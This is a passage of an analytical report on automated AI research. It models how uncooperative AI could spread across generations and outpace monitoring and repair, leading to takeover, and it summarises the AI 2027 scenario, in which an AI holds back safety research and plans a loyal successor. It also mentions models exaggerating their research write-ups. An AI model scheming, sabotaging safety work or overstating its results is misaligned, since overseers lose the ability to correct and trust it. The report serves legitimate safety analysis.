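With these values, repairs stop about 28 per cent of uncooperative work today. The uncooperative share rises from 5 to about 25 per cent for two reasons. First, human labour becomes a smaller part of the total. People leak, but they have no uncooperative pool of their own to reproduce, so today they dilute the one that AI has. If human labour shrank to nothing and repairs still stopped 28 per cent of uncooperative work, the uncooperative share would be about 16 per cent under the equations. Second, the proportion of uncooperative work that repairs stop falls to about 19 per cent, which raises the uncooperative share from about 16 to about 25 per cent.

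The balance at 25 per cent is fragile. If uncooperative work reached half of the total, about 49 per cent of new work would be uncooperative, so the share would barely fall, and a very small change would make it rise instead. David Johnston, the model's main author, reports in *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control* that raising relative self-propagation by 3 to 4 per cent leads to a complete takeover by uncooperative AI.

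EleutherAI treats any share above 10 per cent as high risk, a threshold it admits is somewhat arbitrary. Each of the following changes would keep the share below that level in the long run, with all other inputs at their central values:

- AI leaks at about half the estimated rate, or below 3 per cent.
- Uncooperative work propagates less than 0.7 times as well as cooperative work.
- Monitoring becomes three times as effective, through extra effort or because problems turn out to be easier to find.
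- Repair becomes about six times as fast.

Faster repair has diminishing returns and can't bring the share much below 8 per cent, because people can repair only what they have found. Better human work at the start doesn't change the long-run outcome. Less leakage from people, for example, lowers the share at first, but as human labour becomes less important, the share rises to the same level it would have reached anyway.

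EleutherAI also ran the model many times with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The uncooperative share stayed below 10 per cent in 35 per cent of these runs. This figure is a weak forecast because it depends on the ranges, some of which EleutherAI chose loosely.

The model's most important assumption is that all the misbehaviour companies observe today could pass itself on to later systems. Johnston says that almost none of it does so now, but expects more to do so in future. If a tenth of misbehaviour passed itself on, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5 per cent instead of 25. The central result therefore combines measurements of how common misbehaviour is now with a guess about what future misbehaviour will be like.

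The model omits some factors that would make the outlook worse. It uses a single self-propagation rate for the whole uncooperative pool, but some kinds of behaviour would spread more readily than others and come to dominate it. Rates could also vary over time, and a period of high rates might do permanent damage, while a period of low rates would help only temporarily. When EleutherAI added large swings in leakage and self-propagation, the proportion of runs that stayed below 10 per cent fell from 35 per cent to between 20 and 27 per cent.

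The model has other limits whose effects on the result are less obvious. It assumes that repairs are never applied to cooperative work by mistake, so it can't show the harm from false alarms. It holds leakage constant, although AI with broader and more ambitious goals might leak more. It also leaves out changes of policy, though companies would presumably act if they found that a fifth of their AI labour was uncooperative. Partly for this reason, EleutherAI trusts the model less when the uncooperative share is high, which is the case in its own central result.

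### Comparison with AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario is similar, but the change is much more abrupt. Agent-3, which cooperates only some of the time, helps supervise the training of Agent-4 but can't understand how it thinks. Agent-4 turns out to be almost wholly uncooperative. It holds back on some safety research and plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

EleutherAI represents this by raising leakage to 0.9, so 90 per cent of the effort to reproduce cooperative AI produces uncooperative AI instead. Monitoring and repair would then have to become 30 times as productive to keep the uncooperative share to just over 10 per cent. In the scenario's more hopeful ending, as EleutherAI reads it, the developers slow AI progress by a factor of about ten and put about ten times as much effort into safety. If diminishing returns mean that ten times the effort produces only about three times the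 results, the two changes together give a factor of roughly 30.

EleutherAI calls this match surprising, but it is weak evidence for either account. AI 2027 never gives a leakage rate, and the result would be very different at 0.8 or 0.99. The more useful disagreement is over whether leakage can jump. It rises sharply and later falls sharply in AI 2027 but stays constant in EleutherAI's model, and EleutherAI thinks the truth is in between. A sudden jump would probably be easier to notice than a slow rise.

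### Why takeoff speed drops out, and when it matters

The model measures time by the growth of AI labour, so it doesn't forecast how fast takeoff will be. Let P be the overall pace of AI development and A the amount of AI labour. New uncooperative work appears at a rate of P × A × (1 − O)G, and all new work at a rate of P × A × F. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the uncooperative fraction of new work, and both P and A cancel. If takeoff is five times as fast, the uncooperative share therefore goes through the same values in a fifth of the time.

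On the central path, the share crosses 10 per cent when AI contributes about ten times as much to AI development as people do. Growing from an equal contribution to ten times as much takes 3.3 doublings, which is about 1.4 years if each doubling takes five months, or a little over three months if each takes one month. The share would cross 10 per cent at the same ratio in either case.

The cancellation works only if monitoring and repair speed up along with everything else, which EleutherAI assumes but doesn't show. The repair rate is the time AI labour takes to double divided by the time known problems take to halve. If a faster takeoff shortens both times equally, the ratio stays at 1.27. But if repairs depend on people to investigate each problem, argue about its cause and approve a change, known problems might go on halving every four months while AI labour doubles every two and a half.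 That would halve the repair rate, and with the other central values unchanged, the uncooperative share in the equations would reach 100 per cent.

A faster takeoff would therefore change the outcome as well as the timing if human-paced correction couldn't keep up. The exact tipping point depends on the same uncertain inputs as before, but the reason there is one does not. This is Carlsmith's worry about safety work that waits for people, expressed as a ratio.

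### The case that AI strengthens oversight

AI could also make oversight easier, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues list several ways. AI systems record their work in far more detail than people do, and companies can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. AI can check other AI, perhaps more cheaply or more thoroughly than people can. It may eventually make fewer mistakes than human researchers, so its work would need less checking. If it takes over routine coding, people will have more time for oversight, though they may spend that time making AI more capable instead.

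The same paper offers programming languages as an analogy. Early programmers wrote instructions close to machine code. Later ones wrote in languages such as Python and left the translation to software. They no longer saw the machine code, but they could build much more complicated programs that still did roughly what they intended. The comparison is encouraging, but translating a programming language is a precisely defined task, and the software that does it rarely makes mistakes. A request to "improve the training method" leaves much more room for error.

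Carlsmith adds an economic reason for optimism. An AI that cheats on tests or flatters its users also hinders capabilities research, which slows the first loop. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to fix these faults, and some of the fixes should also help with safety. However, this incentive addresses only part of the problem. Capabilities researchers can often use a single number to tell whether a change worked, but safety is harder to measure. If researchers observe less misbehaviour, the model may be misbehaving less often or may have become better at hiding it.

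How far AI can help therefore depends on the kind of safety research. Carlsmith thinks much safety research resembles ordinary science, in which people propose explanations, run experiments and check predictions. People have a good record of judging such work, but a much worse one where the main test is whether an argument seems convincing, as in philosophy or in forecasting the distant future. Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to develop better ways of judging the rest.

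Johnston argues that keeping most AI cooperative also protects the methods used to keep it cooperative. If uncooperative AI can sabotage only one piece of research in 50, it will struggle to prevent a discovery that many other projects could make. And if some hidden way of spreading uncooperative behaviour exists, the much larger cooperative side will probably find it first. Johnston calls these plausible answers, not proofs, and they apply only while uncooperative AI remains a small minority. EleutherAI's model also leaves out measures that limit the harm an uncooperative system can do even if nobody has detected that it is uncooperative.

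As Christiano pointed out in 2019, people who need AI to check AI also need some reason to trust the checkers. Carlsmith replies that the first automated safety researchers need only match the best human experts, so other experts could judge their work, with help from AI, much as they judge one another's. Those researchers could then help to check slightly more capable ones, and so on. Judging them would be harder if some were secretly working against their developers, and Carlsmith regards that as a serious way for the plan to fail. It could also fail if a company built trustworthy AI safety researchers but didn't give them enough time or computing power to finish the work.

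## What past data show about returns to research and the need for compute

If AI took over all AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed, software progress would keep accelerating as long as r, the returns to research, stayed above 1 and AI labour could make up for the lack of additional compute. No company has been in that position, so researchers have to estimate r and the need for compute from years when people did the research and compute was growing very quickly. The past data are therefore least informative about this scenario, which is the most important one.

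### Estimating r from growth rates

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency triples every year while research effort doubles, r is about 1.6, because tripling is about 1.6 doublings.

This works only if efficiency grows by a steady percentage each year. In Jones's equation, more research effort raises the growth rate of efficiency, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas lowers it:

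percentage change in the growth rate = λ × (growth of effort) − β × (growth of efficiency)

When growth is steady, the left-hand side is zero, and dividing one growth rate by the other gives λ/β, which is r. The same division overestimates r if progress is slowing down and underestimates it if progress is speeding up.

Research effort is hard to measure because it combines people and compute. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of spending. They estimate that efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year, which puts r at 1, the threshold. Their estimate leaves out the compute that companies use to run AI researchers, because no spending data exist for it. That compute may now matter a great deal. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

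### Estimates from AI and other software

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimated r for five kinds of software. The best data came from the chess program Stockfish, because chess ratings measure how much each version improved. The estimate for Stockfish was 0.825, which is below the threshold. Simply dividing the growth rates would probably have given a much higher figure. Even for Stockfish, the evidence that research effort caused the improvement is weak. For example, a program that is improving quickly may attract more contributors.

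In 2025, Ho and Parker Whitfill applied the same approach to three areas of AI, measuring research effort by publications. Chan and colleagues report in their paper on intelligence explosions that the central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. The table compares the 90 per cent intervals from the two studies.

| Field | Erdil and colleagues | Ho and Whitfill |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
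| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 0.46 to 3.67 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 1.28 to 6.90 | |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 0.25 to 3.10 | |

Most of the intervals include 1. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, summarizes the earlier results as a single figure of about 1.25, which hides their uncertainty. The agreement between the two studies is weak evidence because they share an author and a method.

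Ho and Whitfill acknowledge serious limitations in their data. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections (shortcuts between a network's layers), which came from computer vision. If research in those fields grew faster or slower than research on language models, the estimate of r will be wrong. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

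They also have doubts about Jones's equation. Economists developed it for economies in which research inputs grow by a few per cent a year, but automation could multiply AI research labour by orders of magnitude within a few years. Taken literally, the equation implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes, even though they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

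Ho and Whitfill's second estimate uses data from OpenAI, whose staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute about 3.7-fold a year from 2022 to 2025. Compute made up roughly two-thirds of research spending, so total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, r was just under 1. This estimate might be too low, because OpenAI also benefits from outside research, which probably grew more slowly.

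That figure describes research in which labour and compute both grow. If compute is fixed and the two inputs combine as a weighted geometric mean, only labour, which has a weight of one third, can grow, and r falls to about 0.3. The same correction lowers the central estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. On this assumption, software progress would accelerate without more chips only if r in the historical data were above 3.

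Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen without that correction. They average the three fields to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as they assume, nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as it is today, and a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

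They say this would happen if r stayed at these levels and no other bottleneck appeared. The speed also depends on an odd value for λ, 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though researchers normally get in one another's way. Ho and Whitfill consider exponents above 1 unrealistic and hope only that the ratio of λ to β is reliable. If λ were 0.6, with r and the time to the first doubling unchanged, progress would take about three years to become ten times as fast.

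### How fast algorithms have improved

Every estimate of r depends on how quickly algorithmic efficiency has been growing, which may be the largest source of uncertainty. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates two ways that AI progress can speed up research. Greater capability lets AI do a larger share of research tasks, and greater efficiency lets the same chips do more work on tasks that AI can already do. An explosion needs both, because without capability gains the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck, and without efficiency gains a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

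Tadepalli estimates r separately for capability and efficiency. The capability figure is 3.45, based mainly on the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete. The efficiency figure is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, so 49 per cent is probably too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips.

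Several estimates of algorithmic progress fall between threefold and fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in 2026, lists three, including a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 50-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025.

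The next table shows how much this matters for r, using the OpenAI figures for growth in staff and compute.

| Efficiency gain per year | r | r with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 30-fold | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 60-fold | 3.6 | 1.2 |

Tenfold progress is well above the threshold if AI labour can fully replace compute, but below it if labour counts for only a third of research effort. Passing the threshold in the last column requires slightly more than thirtyfold progress a year, which is faster than most estimates but within Ho's range.

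Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure progress. Some compare the least compute that anyone has needed to reach a given capability at different dates. This method can give absurd results because there are so few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 240 million in a year. Others fit a statistical model to many systems. An influential 2024 study by Ho and others found threefold progress a year, but it assumed that every company had equally good software at any given time. Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower.

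The higher estimates also measure something slightly different. MIRI's figure is for catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. A developer can reduce that compute by distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. In one early case, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. But distillation needs a better model to learn from, so it is much less help in improving on the best model in the world. Catch-up rates are therefore a poor guide to whether an explosion is possible.

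### Gains that depend on scale

The 2024 study estimated that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced this gain. They removed the improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the improvements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

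They then compared the transformer with an LSTM, the older design it replaced. Together, all the changes they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient at small scale. Multiplying the separate effects would have given 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they didn't test, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

The missing gains appeared when they trained larger models. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they lowered the target for prediction error. They estimate that the advantage was about 77-fold at the amounts of compute developers used in 2017, and that by 2023 it was 352-fold even for an early version of the transformer. After 2017, developers could increase the advantage just by training the same design with more compute.

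A better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, also helped large models more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. These two changes produced 88 per cent of that gain, measured in doublings. For a very small training run, the gain over the same period may have been only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware.

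There may be no single rate of algorithmic progress, because the measured rate depends on the baseline algorithm. Suppose developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because they are always about twice as efficient as those.

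This makes the usual estimates of r too high for a company with fixed compute. Those estimates attribute all the growth in efficiency to researchers, including the part that came from training an existing design on more chips. That part would stop if the supply of chips stopped growing.

It is harder to say how far r would fall. A company that automated its research would have a fixed but very large amount of compute. If its AI researchers discovered something as important as the transformer, the company would immediately get the full benefit at that scale, losing only the further growth in that benefit that comes from adding chips. The fall in r therefore depends heavily on how often AI could make discoveries that important. Human researchers made only one comparable discovery in the period Gundlach and colleagues studied, though they had little reason to look for designs suited to a fixed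 stock of chips.

The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the results for 2023 are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data, which may be responsible for much of recent progress. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier, yet their designs aren't very different. Capabilities also kept improving in the year before Ho wrote, although training compute grew little. If better data explain these gains, AI might keep making progress with a fixed supply of chips by filtering data or designing better practice tasks.

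Ho concludes that faster software progress makes an explosion more likely and scale dependence makes it less likely. On balance, Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than before, but still gives about a 15 per cent chance that automated research would make software 100,000 times as efficient within a year.

### Whether AI labour can replace compute

The threshold of 3 assumed that labour and compute combine as a weighted geometric mean. The threshold is lower if they are easier to substitute for each other, and if they are strong complements, there may be no explosion at any plausible r. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how substitutable they are from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024.

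Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that decade. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu found that compute per employee rose by about 2.6 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in pay relative to the price of compute. This implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, well above the value of 1 that separates substitutes from complements.

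Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate with a different measure of compute. If researchers have to test ideas on models close to the size of the largest ones, a chip-hour becomes less useful to them as those models grow. They therefore counted how many near-frontier experiments each company could afford. Although compute became cheaper, each experiment needed so much more of it that the price of an experiment rose faster than pay. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that they couldn't easily use people instead. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

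Under the first result, a software explosion is possible if r is above 1. Under the second, it is possible only if a fixed number of human researchers could also cause one, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. The staff numbers include people who don't do research, and many of the pay figures come from sources such as job adverts. In one of the paper's checks, calculating compute prices differently reduced the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. That is slightly below 1, the threshold under which labour and compute are complements, though at 0.89 the limit on gains from labour alone would still be very high.

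The figure for research compute is the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments that a company could run constant in their data. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

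Epoch AI estimates that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in the same year went to experiments. That is nine units of experimental compute for each unit used in final training runs, 27 times the ratio that Whitfill and Wu used. Definitions may explain some of the gap, because Epoch AI counts all training that did not directly produce a released model as experimental. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar splits for Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 family of open models. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect Whitfill and Wu's results, which depend only on how the ratio changed over time, but nobody has published a record of those changes.

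The 90 per cent figure shows that companies find experiments very valuable at current prices, but not how many experiments they would need if they had far more researchers, or better ones, to choose and design them.

### Trials that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill think that further analysis of the existing data would reveal little more, and they want researchers to run experiments. One proposal is to randomly assign compute budgets to groups of researchers and measure how much software progress each group makes. Another is to test whether the methods that work best in small training runs also work best in large ones. If they do, compute would be less of a bottleneck. Only a few companies have enough compute for the largest of these tests.

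Cunningham and colleagues suggest also varying labour, by giving teams random amounts of labour and compute. Because this would be expensive with human researchers, a company could vary the amount of AI labour instead. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. The answers would only be opinions, but from people who regularly make these trade-offs.

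A randomised trial could help show how well AI labour substitutes for compute. Suppose the two start out equally important and a group is given ten times as much AI labour on the same chips. Its research effort should rise more than fivefold if labour and compute are perfect substitutes, but less than twofold if they combine as a harmonic mean. However, a short trial couldn't show how quickly ideas become harder to find, and an intelligence explosion would involve far more than a tenfold increase in labour.

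The most decisive trial would therefore need to run longer. A company could give several teams of AI researchers the same fixed set of chips and different amounts of AI labour, then let them build on their own discoveries over many rounds. After each round, it would test their best methods in a full-sized training run on separate compute. The software view would have strong support if efficiency at full size kept doubling more than once for each doubling of cumulative AI labour. If the teams with more labour soon did no better than the others, compute would be the bottleneck.

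## How much AI speeds up AI research today

Nobody has run that trial, but AI companies publish figures on how much of their own research AI now does. The figures seem to conflict because they measure four different things: how much of the code AI writes, how many tasks it completes without help, how much more each researcher produces, and how fast the resulting models improve. A company can have AI write all its code and still wait just as long for its experiments to finish.

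### Code

In May 2026, AI wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share at Google rose from 25 per cent in October 2024 to 75 per cent in 2026.

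These shares don't show whether anyone is working faster, since AI might be typing what people used to type. The volume of code is more informative. Anthropic's engineers merged about the same number of lines of code per person per day from 2021 to 2024, but eight times as many by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

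Thomas Kwa of METR considered what eight times as much code implies for research, and concluded that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers (Kwa, 2026). As an invented example, suppose output is a weighted geometric mean of code and everything else a researcher does, and everything else stays the same. If the two have equal weight, eight times the code gives 2.8 times the output. If code has a weight of only a third, output doubles. But Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If AI uses two lines where a person would have used one, useful code has only quadrupled, and output in the example rises to only 2 or 1.6 times its original level. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modelling and the conclusion.

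### Tasks that AI completes alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents complete research tasks unaided. The success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate depends heavily on the type of work. The table includes two more figures from the same research, as reported in the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

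| Type of task | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

Some of the improvement in the agents' success rate may come from which tasks researchers give them, as OpenAI acknowledges in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). If researchers learn which tasks agents do well and delegate only those, the success rate rises even if the agents stay the same. The success rate can also understate how much the agents have improved, if researchers start giving them harder tasks.

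OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The word "can" somewhat overstates the system's independence, because over the previous six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded.

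Anthropic's figures show a similar trend. Chan and colleagues report that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Claude also succeeded without correction in 76 per cent of the most open-ended coding sessions in May, up from 26 per cent six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged these sessions, so those with mistakes that Claude tends to overlook could have counted as successes.

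Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose what to do next in a research session. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them to suggest the next step. A judge model, which was given the outcome of the session, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51 per cent of the time, and those of the best model of April 2026 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been good, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The test is useful for tracking improvement, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the 129 moments were all ones where the researcher had chosen badly.

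### Tests of research ability

Models do extremely well on research tasks with a fixed goal and an automatic score. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so it is not an estimate of how much faster Anthropic could train a real model.

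Epoch AI set a harder problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed method they hadn't seen, and could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups exaggerated the results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations also fell short on open-ended research.

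METR measured how agents' progress depends on spending, using a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 worth of labour on each 1 per cent gain in speed. An agent found its first gains much more cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. The expenditure horizon is METR's term for the amount of spending at which people and agents achieve the same gain. The exact amount is uncertain because the agent's results come from a single run. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that buying more AI labour currently adds little once agents have found the easy improvements.

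These tests measure agents working alone. A researcher who supplies the idea and leaves the rest to an agent could still gain a great deal. The Decoder reports that METR would want to measure that gain with a controlled experiment comparing the same researchers with and without AI.

### How much more researchers produce

Most evidence on researchers' productivity comes from their own estimates. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. By October, staff using its best internal model put the gain at about 12 times on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the October figure very weak evidence,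 partly because it came from informal Slack polls that people had answered with little thought.

Outside the leading companies, reported gains are smaller. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about how AI tools affected their work around March 2026, asking separately about its speed and value. Respondents reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ a lot because AI makes less important jobs worth doing. For example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software in April 2026, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Counting them as four years of extra output would be misleading, because Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to do them.

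Experiments don't rely on self-reports, but they have become harder to run. In early 2025, METR found that AI made experienced open-source developers take 19 per cent longer to complete tasks. In a later study, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced completion time by 18 per cent for developers from the original group and by 4 per cent for new recruits. Both 95 per cent intervals include zero. The study probably missed some of the largest gains, because the developers and tasks that AI helps most were less likely to be included. These results give good reason to distrust self-reports, but they are not a reliable measure of how much AI helps researchers in late 2026.

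OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its compute. If 60 people with agents get as much done as 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Someone whom agents made four times as productive should be willing to give up three-quarters of the team. The question was hypothetical, and some respondents may have imagined falling back on older AI tools, in which case the total gain from AI would be larger. Even so, 1.7 is much closer to the result of METR's survey than to those of Anthropic's polls.

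### How fast the models improve

The best evidence on the overall pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated that the overall pace of progress had doubled, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

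The result depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index may exaggerate progress because it favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* acknowledges that a single jump with Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged, could explain the scores of public models. The stronger case for acceleration comes from Anthropic's unreleased models.

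METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of it. If so, AI's effect on software progress was larger than the overall acceleration. Suppose that half of earlier progress came from software and half from compute, as Forethought assumed. If the total pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI would have raised software's contribution from 0.5 to 1.3. Software progress would then be about 2.6 times as fast as before, compared with Forethought's median estimate of 8 times for a fully automated company.

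In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate but less informative than "about 2" would have been.

Other companies report less acceleration. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 in Epoch AI's estimate of the trend since late 2024. That is only 17 per cent faster, and the two figures cover different periods. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said advances in AI self-improvement had sped up development, according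 to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). The October finding deserves more weight because it came from measurements, while the later remark came from a newspaper interview. But Kavukcuoglu was talking about newer models, so both could be right.

### The 15 per cent threshold

Anthropic's speed-up didn't happen on fixed compute, so it can't show whether the loop would sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues test this by multiplying three numbers:

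loop strength = r × g × c

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is above 1. The first, r, is the returns to research. The second, g, is the proportional increase in research effort when AI gains one point on Epoch's index. The third, c, is the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7.

Cunningham and colleagues use their own estimate of 1 for r, and set c at 6.5 based on how scores rise with training compute. With those values, g has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. If efficiency doubles, AI's score rises by about 4.5 points. If each point raises research effort by 15 per cent, effort roughly doubles too. Since r is 1, that is just enough to keep efficiency doubling at the same pace, and any larger gain in effort would speed it up.

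To estimate the actual value of g, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the start and a fourfold gain at the end. That is about 9 per cent a point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Passing the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

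The next table changes one assumption at a time. The tenfold growth of AI labour, its one-fifth share of spending and the halved value of c are invented examples.

| Assumption | Gain in effort per point | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| Central calculation | 9% | 15% |
| The true productivity gain is twofold | 4% | 15% |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labour, which is a third of research effort | 3% | 15% |
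| AI labour is a fifth of research spending and grows tenfold a year | 9% | 19% |
| Efficiency gains raise capability half as much (c = 3.25) | 9% | 31% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 9% | 7% |

The fourfold gain is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues accept, because it comes from a poll of Anthropic's staff. It also measures each person's output, while research effort includes compute for experiments, which doesn't quadruple when people work faster. Both problems make the loop look stronger than it is. The comparison is also loose because the poll was about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from Opus 4.8.

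The estimate of r leaves out the fast-growing compute used to run AI researchers, so total research effort has probably grown faster than the calculation assumes. Unless efficiency gains have also sped up, r is below 1 and the threshold is higher.

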